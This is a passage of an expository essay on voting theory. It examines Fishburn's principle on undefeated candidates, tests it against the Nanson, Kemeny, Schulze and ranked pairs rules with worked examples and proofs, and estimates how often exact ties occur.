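|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 23 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 21 |

The original version removes B, C and W together and elects A. W is the only undefeated candidate, so the rule violates even the inclusion version of the principle.

Nanson believed that the result of his method "cannot be shown to be erroneous in any case". He had proved that the winner always comes from what is now called the Smith set. W draws with everyone, so the Smith set contains all four candidates and A passes this test. But eight of the fourteen voters prefer C to A, while no majority prefers anyone to W. Nanson's test does not reflect this difference because it depends only on outright wins.

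Nanson removed average-scoring candidates to reduce the number of counts. He expected about half the candidates to drop out each time, so eight candidates would usually need no more than three counts. When the University of Melbourne adopted his system in the 1920s, it removed only the lowest candidate each time. Baldwin (1926) explains in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* that the scrutineers now recorded all the head-to-head results in a table, so the extra rounds took only a few minutes. One of the first elections had 1,550 ballots and six candidates, and another had 688 and nine. Both ballot totals are even, so exact draws were possible, though unlikely.

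The change prevents both milder versions from removing an undefeated candidate. Undefeated candidates have at least *n*/2 votes in every contest, so their scores are never below average. They can have the lowest score only if all the scores are equal, and then the count stops. The Melbourne rules lose some of this protection because they must produce a single winner. If three or more candidates share the lowest score, the returning officer chooses whom to exclude. In Election 3, the officer could exclude W straight away.

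The milder versions may still keep defeated candidates. In the fourteen-voter example, both remove C first. Among the other three, A has 17 points, W has 14 and B has 11, so they remove B next. A and W then draw 7–7 and both win, although A lost to C. As with Kemeny's rule, a defeated winner must have drawn with every undefeated candidate. This is because everyone left when the count stops has the average score, so an undefeated candidate must have drawn with each of the others left.

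Niou (1987), in *A note on Nanson's rule*, pointed out that much of the literature had misstated the rule and that the different versions can elect different candidates. He also gave a counterexample showing that the original version satisfies the "strong Condorcet condition" but not the "weak" one. His adjectives describe the winner, so the strong condition concerns candidates who beat everyone. Fishburn's 1973 terms would reverse these names. The lowest-score version is also called Baldwin's rule, as Menon and Larson (2015) note in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*.

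### Why single-peaked profiles remove the extra winners

Brandt and colleagues prove that Kemeny's rule, the Schwartz set and the two milder Nanson versions obey the strict principle on single-peaked profiles. Their proof relies on a fact they credit to Duncan Black, that majorities on such profiles are transitive, meaning that if *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*, then *x* beats *z*.

With an even number of voters, this is true of wins but not of draws. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* gives an example equivalent to two copies of Election 1 (BAC, CBA). A draws with C and C draws with B, but every voter prefers B to A.

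To prove that wins are transitive, suppose *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z*. One of the three is between the other two on the line, and no voter ranks that candidate last of the three.

1. If *y* is in the middle, every voter who prefers *x* to *y* must rank *z* last. These voters are a majority, and they all prefer *x* to *z*.
2. If *x* is in the middle, every voter who prefers *y* to *z* must rank *z* last. These voters are also a majority, and they all prefer *x* to *z*.
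3. If *z* is in the middle, every voter who prefers *y* to *z* must rank *x* last. A majority then prefers *y* to *x*, which contradicts the assumption that *x* beats *y*. So *z* cannot be in the middle.

Any defeated candidate D is beaten by someone, who may be beaten by someone else, and so on. This chain cannot repeat a candidate, because transitivity would then require that candidate to beat themselves. It must therefore end at an undefeated candidate, who by transitivity beats D directly. But under all four rules, a defeated candidate can win only if they drew with every undefeated candidate, so D cannot win. Since the rules always elect all the undefeated candidates, the winners are exactly those candidates.

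Brandt and colleagues use a different argument for Kemeny's rule, and it proves more. Any ranking disagrees with at least the smaller side in each head-to-head contest, so its cost is at least the sum of these minorities. A ranking reaches this lower limit only by agreeing with every majority. If there is no cycle, such a ranking exists, because we can put any undefeated candidate first, then someone whom none of the remaining candidates beats, and so on. A defeated candidate can't come first, because whoever beat them has to be higher.

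This argument works whenever majorities do not cycle, even if they are not transitive. In Election 2, for example, W beats X and X beats A, but W only draws with A. The ranking WXABC is still the only one that agrees with every majority, so W is the sole Kemeny winner. The Schwartz set also obeys the principle whenever there is no cycle, because a candidate who loses to another then has no chain of majority wins back to the one who beat them.

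Nanson's rule does need transitivity. All three versions elect W alone in Election 2, but they can fail on a similar profile. Suppose four voters rank the candidates WXAB, three rank them ABWX and one ranks them XABW. W beats X by 7 to 1, X beats A and B by 5 to 3, A beats B by 8 to 0, and W draws with A and B. There is no cycle, and only W is undefeated. The scores are 15 for W and A, 11 for X and 7 for B, with an average of 12. In every version, X and B drop out, together or one after the other. A's only defeat was to X, so it no longer counts, and W and A both win after drawing 4–4.

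The lowest-score version has the same problem with three candidates, as we can see by deleting B from these ballots. This helps clarify the "weak Condorcet efficiency" that *When ties are possible* proves for Nanson's and Baldwin's rules with three candidates. If a final draw counts as a shared win, the property must allow defeated winners, and it seems to require only that at least one winner be undefeated.

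The proof uses only transitivity, so it also covers other kinds of profile. In a single-crossing profile, the voters can be lined up so that the preference between any two candidates changes at most once along the line. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* describes single-peaked and single-crossing preferences as the two most studied restrictions that make majorities transitive. With an even number of single-crossing voters, one candidate beats another exactly when both middle voters prefer the first, so wins are again transitive and the four rules obey the principle.

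The theorem's guarantee can fail when voters submit incomplete ballots, even if they all agree on the candidates' left-to-right order. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) considers voters who rank only their favourites and leave the rest tied at the bottom. Their ballots may produce a cycle even if every one could be completed in a single-peaked way. Suppose two voters list only A, four list only C, and three rank BAC. Each ballot fits the line A, B, C, but A beats C by 5 to 4, C beats B by 4 to 3, and B beats A by 3 to 2.

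### Rules that fail even along a line

Election 1 is single-peaked, and B and C are both undefeated, but Dodgson's rule, Black's rule, Copeland's rule with β below 1 and the original Nanson rule all elect B alone because B beat A. Transitivity guarantees that each defeated candidate has lost to an undefeated one, but a rule can still rank one undefeated candidate above another. The original Nanson rule eliminates C because its two draws give it exactly the average score of 2. Milder versions of the rule eliminate only A, and B and C then draw.

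| Rule | Election 1 | Election 2 | Election 3 | Strict principle in general | On single-peaked profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | B, C | W | W, A, B, C | breaks | obeys |
| Schwartz set | B, C | W | W, A, B, C | breaks | obeys |
| Nanson, below average removed | B, C | W | W, A, B, C | breaks | obeys |
| Nanson, lowest removed | B, C | W | W, A, B, C | breaks | obeys |
| Nanson, original | B | W | W, A, B, C | breaks | breaks |

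Dodgson's rule, Copeland's rule and Nanson's original rule all fail in Election 1 but obey the inclusion version on single-peaked profiles. Brandt and colleagues prove this for Dodgson's rule, so a result like X's victory in Election 2 cannot happen on those profiles. For the other two, take a defeated candidate D and an undefeated candidate U who beats D. Under Copeland's rule, U scores more than D because U beats D and everyone D beats, and loses to nobody. Under Nanson's original rule, U has a win and no defeats while D remains, so U's score is above average and U outlasts D.

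Black's rule can elect a defeated candidate even when the profile is single-peaked. Suppose three voters have the ballot ABCDE, one has BCDEA and two have CDEBA. These ballots are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D, E. The two middle voters' favourites are A and B, so only these two are undefeated. They tie 3–3, so Black's rule uses Borda scores. C has 17 points, B has 15, A has 12, D has 11 and E has 5. C wins, although four of the six voters prefer B to C.

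### One method for many rules

On single-peaked profiles, all the rules that obey the strict principle elect the same candidates, namely the two middle voters' favourites and everyone between them on the line. If the line is not given, a computer can find one quickly. Winners under Kemeny's rule, Young's rule and the weak Dodgson rule are therefore easy to compute on these profiles, though they can be extremely hard to compute on others.

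The standard Dodgson rule needs its own method, because it may choose among the undefeated candidates. Brandt and colleagues show that an undefeated candidate's score can be found by considering changes to at most two ballots. Suppose P is undefeated but has tied with some rivals to P's left. Any voter who prefers the furthest of these rivals to P also prefers the nearer ones to P, so P can gain the missing vote against all of them by moving up on one ballot. P can do the same on a second ballot for the rivals to the right. A computer tries every suitable pair of ballots and keeps the pair that needs the fewest swaps. With a thousand voters, there are fewer than a million pairs for each candidate.

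This surprised Brandt and colleagues a little, because the altered ballots may no longer be single-peaked. The method covers only undefeated candidates, which is enough to find the winners. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* later gave a fast way to compute any candidate's Dodgson score on these profiles.

The same simplicity helps a briber work out whether buying a limited number of ballots is enough to make a favourite win. Under Llull's rule this problem is NP-complete in general, and under Kemeny's rule it is at least as hard as finding the winner. For single-peaked profiles, Brandt and colleagues give a fast method that works for every rule obeying the strict principle on those profiles. Even on them, the problem is NP-complete under both rules if voters differ in both price and voting weight.

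## Reasons to reject the strict principle: reversed ballots, clones and candidates who tie with everyone

In Election 3, Kemeny's rule and the Schwartz set elect three defeated candidates alongside W, the only undefeated one. Markus Schulze, whose own Condorcet-consistent rule gives the same result, thinks this is necessary. He argues in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that no rule can satisfy even the inclusion version of Fishburn's principle and also treat reversed ballots and clones properly. Barberà and Bossert instead object that a candidate who ties with everyone is as much a loser as a winner.

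### Schulze's rule and ranked pairs

Schulze proposed his rule in 1997 as a small modification of maximin that would answer critics' complaints about the Smith set, clones and reversed ballots. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over four million members now use it.

The rule measures the strength of a comparison of *x* with *y* by its margin, the number of votes for *x* minus the number for *y*, so a win is positive, a tie is zero and a defeat is negative. A path from *x* to *y* is a chain of comparisons that starts with *x* and ends with *y*, and its strength is that of its weakest comparison. Candidate *x* disqualifies *y* if the strongest path from *x* to *y* is stronger than the strongest path from *y* to *x*. The winners are the candidates whom nobody disqualifies.

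In Nurmi's 29-voter profile, for example, A beats B by 13 votes, C beats A by 9, B beats C by 7, and all three beat D by 1. B's direct win over C has strength 7, but C has a path to B through A with strength 9, so C disqualifies B. C also disqualifies A, because C's direct win over A has strength 9 and A's strongest path back, through B, has strength 7. D loses to all three, so it can't disqualify any of them. C wins, whereas Dodgson's rule and maximin elect D.

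Tideman's ranked pairs rule takes the wins in order, starting with the largest margin, and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In Nurmi's profile it keeps A's win over B and C's win over A, rejects B's win over C, and also elects C. *p-orderings* (2025) explains that the method drops the weakest link of a cycle and gives a unique ranking if no two margins are equal. When margins are equal, the result depends on how we break the ties. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* breaks them in a fixed order, so its version always has exactly one winner. A rule that always has one winner can't obey the strict principle, which requires two winners in Election 1. If we instead elect everyone who could win under some way of breaking the ties, ranked pairs gives the same results as Schulze's rule in all three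 test elections: B and C in Election 1, W in Election 2, and all four candidates in Election 3.

Under Schulze's rule, W cannot win Election 3 alone because W ties with every other candidate. No path to or from W is stronger than zero, so W neither disqualifies anyone nor is disqualified. A, B and C have equally strong paths to one another around their cycle, so none of them disqualifies another. *Axiomatic Tools* proves that a candidate who ties with everyone is never the only Schulze winner. Schulze's rule therefore breaks Fishburn's principle whenever the only undefeated candidate ties with everyone.

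Schulze also proves that under his rule every undefeated candidate wins, and that a defeated candidate can win only if it ties with every undefeated one. Like Kemeny's rule, his rule therefore satisfies the strict principle on single-peaked profiles. Its winners always belong to the Schwartz set, so it can violate the principle only when majority preferences form a cycle.

Ties and cycles do occur together. In 2011 the Pirate Party used Schulze's rule to choose its top candidate for the Berlin state election. With seven candidates, the 106 valid ballots produced three majority cycles and two exact ties. Every candidate lost to at least one other, so Fishburn's principle did not apply.

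### Reversed ballots

Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, quote a story by Saari and Barney about a departmental election. After the result is announced, the department learns that the chair read every ballot upside down, treating each voter's favourite as their last choice. The chair recounts the ballots correctly and announces the same winner, which would outrage the voters. Reversal symmetry, which Dodgson's rule fails, forbids a sole winner from winning again when every ballot is reversed.

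Reversing the ballots in Election 3 (WABC, WBCA, WCAB, ABCW, BCAW, CABW) reverses the cycle, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. W still ties 3–3 with each of them and is the only undefeated candidate. A rule has to elect someone, so under the inclusion version it must elect W alone both times, which means no rule that satisfies the inclusion version can be reversal symmetric. Schulze's rule avoids the problem by electing all four candidates both times.

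This conflict is quite narrow. Reversing the ballots turns every win into a defeat, so only a candidate who ties with everyone can be undefeated both before and after. If that candidate is the only undefeated one, the others must all lose to one another, which requires a cycle of at least three and therefore at least four candidates in total. Bubboloni and Gori prove that with four candidates and at most five voters, maximin, which obeys the strict principle, never elects the same sole winner on the original and reversed ballots, but that it can with six voters. Election 3 therefore has the fewest voters possible for a four-candidate example.

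Maximin also violates reversal symmetry in elections without ties, but Fishburn's principle does not cause this. In the earlier nine-voter profile, maximin elects D, who loses every contest. Reversing the ballots makes D the strict Condorcet winner, so maximin elects D again. Every candidate lost at least one contest before the reversal, so the principle did not require D to win the first time.

The full principle fails a stricter test even in Election 1. Bubboloni and Gori distinguish three grades of reversal bias, and a rule avoids the mildest only if it never elects the same candidate before and after a reversal unless everyone wins. On the ballots BAC and CBA, the full principle elects B and C. On the reversed ballots, CAB and ABC, it elects A and C, so C wins both times. The inclusion version does not require C to win, so a rule may elect B alone and then A alone. The Borda count and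 Copeland's rule do that, and Bubboloni and Gori prove that both always pass the test.

A defender of the principle can reply that half the voters prefer W to each rival both before and after the reversal, so the stability argument for electing W holds both times. If the committee instead draws lots among all four candidates, it has a three in four chance of electing someone whom four of the six voters would replace with the same rival.

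I think this is a good reply if an election is meant to find someone acceptable, but not if it is meant to identify the best candidate. The defender has to accept that "W wins" may only mean that nobody has a better claim, and that W would also win an election for the worst candidate.

The defender can still keep reversal symmetry for every sole winner who has at least one win or defeat. Consider a rule that elects all the undefeated candidates if there are any and otherwise uses Schulze's rule. Schulze proves that his rule never elects a candidate who has lost at least once and beaten nobody. This covers both ways in which the two steps could conflict:

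1. A sole undefeated candidate with at least one win has no wins and at least one defeat after the reversal. That candidate is no longer undefeated, and Schulze's rule would not elect them either.
2. Suppose nobody is undefeated at first, and Schulze's rule elects *x* alone. If *x* were undefeated after the reversal, *x* would have had no wins before it and at least one defeat, so Schulze's rule could not have elected *x*.

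If nobody is undefeated before or after the reversal, Schulze's rule, which is reversal symmetric, decides both times. The combined rule is as artificial as the weak Black rule, but it means the defender needs an exception only for candidates who tie with everyone.

### Clones

Suppose six voters choose between W and K, and three prefer each. The strict principle requires both to win. Now K's party replaces K with three similar candidates, A, B and C, whom every voter places where K used to be. If the voters disagree about the three so that each loses to another, as in Election 3, the principle requires W alone to win. K's party has lost its share of the win by running three candidates instead of one, although no voter has changed their mind about W.

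Independence of clones requires one of K's replacements to win if K would have won. Schulze's proof also covers the inclusion version, which would allow a rule to elect only one of W and K. The rule must elect at least one of them, and we can replace a winner with three clones that beat one another in a cycle. The other candidate is then the only undefeated one and must win alone, so no clone wins and the rule is not independent of clones.

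A candidate's opponents may supply the clones. Schulze describes a Russian election in which two lookalikes of Boris Vishnevsky legally changed their names to his and stood against him. They received 608 and 510 votes. Vishnevsky received 11,062 and lost to a candidate with 12,412, so the trick made no difference, but it could have changed the result of a closer race.

Under the strict principle, though, this trick works only if K's own supporters don't all favour the same clone. Half the voters prefer K to W. If all of them rank A above B and C, A is first on half the ballots and cannot lose to anyone, however W's supporters rank the three. A then ties with W and keeps K's share of the win. In Election 3, each of K's three supporters has a different favourite.

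The principle also never lets candidates gain from having clones. An outsider does as well against each clone as against K, so cloning K cannot change whether an outsider is undefeated. If K loses to an outsider, so does every clone. The only possible change is that K was undefeated but every clone is defeated. Under the principle, this moves the win from K's side to someone else only if K had tied with another undefeated candidate.

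So a defender can say that the voters never rejected K, whereas each of A, B and C has a rival whom four of the six voters prefer. The winner has to be one person, and K's side has not agreed on who that should be, even if the clones look like one option to W's supporters. The drawback is that parties must sometimes settle on a candidate before the vote, which clone independence is meant to make unnecessary. Some may not mind this. According to Schulze, Felsenthal refuses to discuss Schulze's rule precisely because it is independent of clones.

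Electing all four candidates does not fully solve the problem either, because the tie still has to be broken. If the committee draws one of the four names at random, K's side has a three in four chance of winning, compared with one in two when K stood alone, so clones help the side that fields them. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice would restore the even chance. Schulze's more detailed definition of his rule does include tie-breaking, but the set of winners alone does not guarantee that clones make no difference.

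The clone argument needs at least four candidates, because two clones cannot form a cycle. The reversal argument also needs at least four, so neither of Schulze's arguments counts against the principle in a three-candidate election. This fits the finding in *When ties are possible* that ranked pairs is weak Condorcet efficient with three candidates.

### A winner who is also a loser

A weak Condorcet loser is a candidate who never wins a head-to-head contest but may tie. Barberà and Bossert point out that a candidate who ties with everyone is both a weak Condorcet winner and a weak Condorcet loser. In Election 3, W is the only candidate of either kind, so no rule can both choose from the weak winners whenever there are any and never choose a weak loser, though each requirement sounds reasonable. Barberà and Bossert conclude that all three of Fishburn's 1977 principles are questionable, since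 each gives weak winners a special status.

They also argue that such candidates are not confined to odd special cases. If half of an even electorate has one ranking and the other half has its reverse, everyone ties with everyone, even though the profile is single-peaked. Another of their examples has two issues, with four candidates at the corners of a square map and a fifth inside it. Three voters favour the candidate in one corner and three favour the candidate in the opposite corner. A voter prefers one candidate to another if the first lies on a shortest route, along a grid of streets, from the voter's favourite to the second. Each voter therefore ranks the candidate in the opposite corner last but can rank the other three in any order, so those three can form a cycle. If they do, the two favourites, who tie with everyone, are the only weak winners and the only weak losers.

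Part of this objection fails because no voting rule can always avoid electing a weak loser. In a two-candidate election with one vote each, both candidates are weak losers, and one of them has to win. This is true whatever we think about weak winners, so the conflict is no reason to reject Fishburn's principle. Schulze repairs the ban on weak losers by exempting those who are also weak winners. His own rule satisfies the repaired version, and so does the combined rule above, which also satisfies the strict principle.

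Election 3 is harder for the defender, because a rule could avoid electing the weak loser, W, by electing A, B or C. The defender must explain why W's lack of defeats should matter more than its lack of wins. The stability argument is again one answer, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a majority should prefer the winner to at least one rival.

### Requiring at least one win

Barberà and Bossert's alternative is based on the intermediate Condorcet winner, an undefeated candidate who has won at least one pairwise contest. An intermediate Condorcet loser has no wins and at least one defeat. Their consistency condition requires a voting rule to choose only intermediate winners whenever any exist, and they add that no intermediate loser should win.

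In Election 1 (BAC, CBA), B beats A and is the only intermediate winner, since C only draws. The condition therefore selects B alone, as Dodgson's rule does. But Dodgson's rule violates the condition in Election 2, where it elects X even though W beats X and is the only intermediate winner. In Election 3 nobody is an intermediate winner, so the condition does not determine who should win.

Barberà and Bossert prove that an intermediate winner exists unless every contest is a tie or there is a majority cycle. If some contest is not a tie, its winner is either undefeated, and so an intermediate winner, or has lost to someone else. The same is true of that person, and so on. The chain must end at an intermediate winner or return to someone already on it, which makes a cycle.

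No rule can satisfy both this condition and the strict principle, because in Election 1 this condition requires {B} and the strict principle requires {B, C}. The inclusion version is compatible with this condition. For example, we could elect the undefeated candidate with the highest Borda score and, when nobody is undefeated, use another rule that never elects an intermediate loser. As in Nanson's counts, a candidate who ties with everyone has only an average score, so an intermediate winner always scores higher.

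Surprisingly, the condition lets a candidate whom everybody ranks last affect who the intermediate winners are. Adding a candidate D at the bottom of both ballots in Election 1 gives BACD and CBAD. C now beats D, so C becomes an intermediate winner alongside B. Barberà and Bossert use an equivalent profile to show this effect.

They therefore consider only the intermediate winners with the most wins, called maximal intermediate winners. B has two wins here and C has one, so B is the only maximal winner with or without D. But a candidate can stop being a maximal winner even when no voter changes how they rank that candidate against anyone else. On the ballots ACBD and BDAC, A beats C, B beats D and every other contest is a tie, so A and B are both maximal winners. If the first voter changes ACBD to ABCD, B also beats C, and A is no longer maximal.

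Barberà and Bossert assess the two groups by three properties. A simple check adds the set of all undefeated candidates to the comparison:

| Property | All undefeated | Intermediate | Maximal intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes anyone whom all voters rank below the same rival | yes | yes | yes |
| Stays the same when a candidate whom everyone ranks last enters | yes | no | yes |
| Drops a member only if some voter ranks them lower against a rival | yes | yes | no |

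Undefeated candidates pass all three tests. If all voters prefer *z* to *y*, then *y* loses to *z* and is not undefeated. A candidate whom everyone ranks last loses to every other candidate, so they are not undefeated either. An undefeated candidate can acquire a defeat only if at least one voter lowers them relative to the opponent who then beats them.

This is the best reply to Barberà and Bossert. Fishburn's set does better than both of their proposals by the standards they use to compare them. Its remaining disadvantage is that it includes candidates who tie with everyone, but excluding them means letting a third candidate decide between two who tie. If A withdraws from Election 1, B and C tie 1–1. Electing B alone when A stands gives B credit for beating A, whom both voters rank below B. Anyone who thinks B deserves that credit must reject the strict principle but can keep the inclusion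 version.

Barberà and Bossert also construct a family of complete rules:

1. If there are intermediate winners, elect all of them.
2. Otherwise remove all the intermediate losers, and repeat this until none are left.
3. Apply any chosen rule, such as the Borda count or plurality voting, to the remaining candidates.

Repeating the removal of losers can change the result. On the ballots ABCDE, BCADE and DCABE, E loses every contest and drops out first. D had beaten only E, so D now has no wins and drops out too. Otherwise, plurality voting would have given D a share of the win. Removing losers never creates a new intermediate winner, so the second step cannot undermine the first. In Election 3 there is nobody to remove, so the result depends on the chosen rule. Maximin elects W, while the Borda count elects all four candidates.

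Schulze's objections apply only partly to these rules. Reversing the ballots turns every intermediate winner into an intermediate loser, whom the rules never elect, so a candidate who wins in the first step cannot also win on the reversed ballots. But the clone argument still applies to Barberà and Bossert's condition once one more candidate is added. Suppose W and K tie and both beat Z, whom everyone ranks last. W and K are then both intermediate winners. If a cycle of three clones replaces K, W becomes the only intermediate winner.

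### A justification that works only for strict winners

Strict Condorcet winners have another advantage, because simple conditions on a voting rule can force it to elect them. Lahiri (2023), in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*, uses two:

- **Global independence of irrelevant alternatives:** If the rule elects *x* but not *y* on one profile, it does not elect *y* on any other profile in which each voter ranks *x* and *y* in the same order as before.
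- **Most probable at the top:** If *x* and *y* take the first two places on every ballot and a majority prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* alone wins.

The second name comes from Lahiri's interpretation of the rankings as one person's preferences in several equally likely future states, but the mathematics is the same for voters.

Lahiri proves that, on profiles with a strict Condorcet winner, a rule meets both conditions if and only if it always elects that candidate alone. To see why the conditions force this, suppose *x* is the strict winner but the rule elects another candidate *y*, perhaps alongside *x*. If we move *x* and *y* to the top of every ballot without changing their order, a majority still prefers *x* to *y*, so *x* wins alone by the second condition. No voter has changed their mind between *x* and *y*, so by the first condition *y* cannot have won on the original ballots.

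The argument breaks down for undefeated candidates, even if there is only one on each profile. Lahiri gives two profiles with six voters, relabelled here:

| Profile | Ballots | A against B | Other results | Only undefeated candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ACB, ACB, ACB, CBA, BCA, BAC | 3–3 | A beats C, C beats B | A |
| Second | ABC, ABC, CAB, CBA, BCA, BCA | 3–3 | B beats C, C beats A | B |

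The first three voters prefer A to B in both profiles, and the last three prefer B to A in both. A rule that elects the only undefeated candidate chooses A in the first profile and B in the second, which violates the independence condition. The inclusion version has the same problem, since it also allows only one outcome in each profile.

Lahiri calls the independence condition "extremely restrictive", which provides much of the defender's reply. Plurality voting also violates it. Lahiri considers rules for three or more candidates that work on every profile and never elect someone whom all voters rank below the same rival. Lahiri proves that such a rule satisfies the condition only if it always follows the ballot of one particular voter. Electing strict winners satisfies the condition only because Lahiri leaves out the profiles that have no strict winner. Failing the condition on a larger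 set of profiles therefore does little damage to Fishburn's principle.

The defender does have to give up the attractive argument that the contest between two candidates is enough by itself to exclude one of them. That argument works when *x* beats everyone, because *y* has lost to *x*. But a tie between A and B excludes neither, and the principle then chooses between them by their results against C.

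## How often the principles change a result

With complete rankings, Fishburn's principle requires more than Condorcet consistency only when some candidate is undefeated but none beats every other. This takes at least one exact tie, which is common in small committees and very unusual among thousands of voters. Condorcet consistency changes the result whenever the rule in use fails to elect a strict Condorcet winner, which can happen without any ties and sometimes does in public elections.

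### The chance of an exact tie

Suppose an even number of voters, *n*, each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. There are 2^*n* equally likely patterns of votes. A tie occurs when exactly *n*/2 voters choose the first candidate, which can happen in *n*!/((*n*/2)!)² ways. With ten voters, 252 of the 1,024 patterns are ties, or about 25%.

For larger electorates, Stirling's formula approximates *n*! by √(2π*n*)(*n*/*e*)^*n*. If we use it for all three factorials and divide by 2^*n*, the large powers cancel:

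chance of a tie ≈ √(2π*n*)/(π*n*) = √(2/(π*n*)).

A hundred times as many voters therefore make a tie only ten times rarer. This assumes that the two candidates are exactly equal in appeal. If each voter independently prefers the first candidate with probability *p*, we multiply the chance by (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2). This factor shrinks very fast as the electorate grows, unless *p* is almost exactly one half. If we instead know nothing about the candidates' popularity and treat every value of *p* as equally likely, every split of the votes from *n*–0 to 0–*n* has the same chance, so the chance of a tie is 1/(*n* + 1).

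| Voters | Fair coin | Each voter leans 55–45 | Popularity unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 23% | 9% |
| 100 | 8% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | practically zero | 0.0001% |

The fair-coin figures are close to an upper limit on the chance of a tie in a single contest between two candidates whom voters judge independently. A modest lean toward one candidate hardly changes that chance in a committee of ten, but it almost rules out a tie in a city.

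Treating votes as independent coin tosses also leaves out any structure in the voters' opinions, and such structure can make ties more common. Suppose six committee members are setting a budget, with single-peaked preferences and six different favourite sums. The two middle members' favourites are then both undefeated, so a tie at the top is certain. When the options are amounts on a fine scale and the number of voters is even, the two middle voters will usually disagree at least slightly, and Fishburn's principle will then require several winners.

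### Three candidates and an even electorate

A tie matters for Fishburn's principle only if it involves an undefeated candidate. If A and B tie but C beats both, C is a strict Condorcet winner and the tie doesn't matter. With three candidates and many voters who rank them at random, this happens in about a third of the cases where A and B tie. In the rest, A or B is undefeated. Any of the three pairs might tie, so the chance that some candidate is undefeated without having beaten everyone is about twice the chance that a given pair ties. That chance is about 16% with 100 voters and 5% with 1,000.

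*When ties are possible* uses a different model, the "Impartial Anonymous Culture", which counts only how many voters have each of the six possible rankings and treats every such tally as equally likely. A tally in which all the voters agree is as likely as one in which they split evenly, so ties are less common than with random voters. The paper estimates the likelihood of each majority ranking with Ehrhart polynomials, which count the whole-number points inside a geometric shape. Here each point is a tally, and the head-to-head results set the boundaries of the shape.

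We can count small cases by hand. Two voters can produce 21 tallies. In 9 of them, both voters have the same first choice, who is a strict Condorcet winner. In the other 12, both first choices are undefeated and nobody beats everyone. In general, 2*k* voters can produce (2*k* + 5)!/(5!(2*k*)!) tallies, and *k*(*k* + 1)²(*k* + 2)²/4 of them have a strict winner. Counting the undefeated candidates in the same way gives these shares:

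| Voters | Strict Condorcet winner | Undefeated candidates only | Nobody undefeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 64.9% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 25.2% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

Four voters cannot produce a cycle of three candidates. The three contests would need at least three votes each for their winners, or nine in total, but each ballot can match at most two of the three results, so four ballots supply at most eight. When a very small even group has no strict winner, the usual reason is therefore a tie. In a group of a few hundred, cycles are already the more common reason under this model. For large *n*, the middle column is close to 15/(4*n*), so it falls much faster than with random voters, where it falls in proportion to 1/√*n*.

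Neither model describes real voters, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten at 1,000 voters. Under both, the principles change results often enough to matter for a panel of four or ten.

### What three candidates hide

*When ties are possible* proves that Baldwin's, Nanson's and Copeland's rules and ranked pairs are weak Condorcet efficient in elections with three candidates. The theorem doesn't cover elections with more candidates, which most of the earlier examples of these rules failing need.

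Under Copeland's rule, a defeated candidate can't win a three-candidate election if another candidate is undefeated. A candidate who has lost one contest has only one other, so they score at most 1 point. If only one candidate is undefeated, that candidate has at least one win and scores at least 1.5 points. If several are undefeated, each scores at least 1 point, while a defeated candidate can't have beaten any of them and scores at most half a point. With more than three candidates, a defeated candidate can win even when another is undefeated, as X does in Election 2.

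The examples against ranked pairs and Nanson's original rule need four candidates, because each has W and a cycle of three others. Even with three candidates, Baldwin's rule can end in a draw between an undefeated candidate and a defeated one, so the theorem must allow an undefeated candidate to win jointly.

The paper adds the Borda count to the list "unless there are no ties". This is right if it means ties between undefeated candidates. When two or more of three candidates are undefeated, any defeated candidate has a below-average Borda score and cannot win. But it does not hold for every profile with a tied contest. Suppose four voters have the ballot ACB, three have CBA and one has BAC. A ties B 4 to 4 and beats C 5 to 3, while C beats B 7 to 1. Only A is undefeated, but C has 10 Borda points to A's 9. Black's rule, which uses the Borda count whenever there is no strict winner, also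 elects C, so it can violate the inclusion version with only three candidates.

For the remaining rules, the paper relies on simulations. In small groups, the best of them is typically the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. The worst is anti-plurality voting, which elects whoever has the fewest last places.

A candidate who ties with every rival, like W in Election 3, is much rarer than a candidate with one tie. With four candidates and *n* random voters, three margins must all be zero, and the chance of this falls in proportion to *n*^(−3/2). With a hundred times as many voters, it is a thousand times less likely. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) calls such a candidate highly unlikely in practice. Schulze's argument from reversed ballots depends on a lone undefeated candidate of this kind, so outside small groups it is an objection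 in principle that hardly matters in practice.

### Two ties in a party nomination

The Berlin Pirate Party's nomination had 106 ballots and seven candidates, which makes 21 head-to-head contests. If the voters had tossed coins, each contest would have had a 7.7% chance of a tie, and we would expect one or two ties in all. Two contests were tied, Wittich against Magalski and Wittich against Weiss.

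Neither tie left anyone undefeated, but one of them enlarged the Smith set. Magalski beat Baum, Baum beat Mayer and Mayer beat Magalski. These three also beat all four of the other candidates, except that Magalski only drew with Wittich. Because of this draw, the Smith set must also include Wittich, then everyone who beat Wittich, and so on until it contains all seven candidates. One more vote for Magalski against Wittich would have reduced it to the first three. The Schwartz set, which ignores draws, contains only those three. Schulze's rule put Magalski first.

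So ties occur at this size, and they can matter to rules that Fishburn's principle does not affect. A single case can't show how often ties leave a candidate undefeated.

### How often elections have a strict winner

Todd and Volić looked for strict Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. The largest comes from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free polling website that the computer scientist Andrew Myers created.

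| Collection | Elections | With a strict winner | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% | 9 options, 33 ballots (polls with a winner) |
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 99.6% | 5 candidates, 70,794 voters |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 98.7% | 7 candidates, 5,125 voters |
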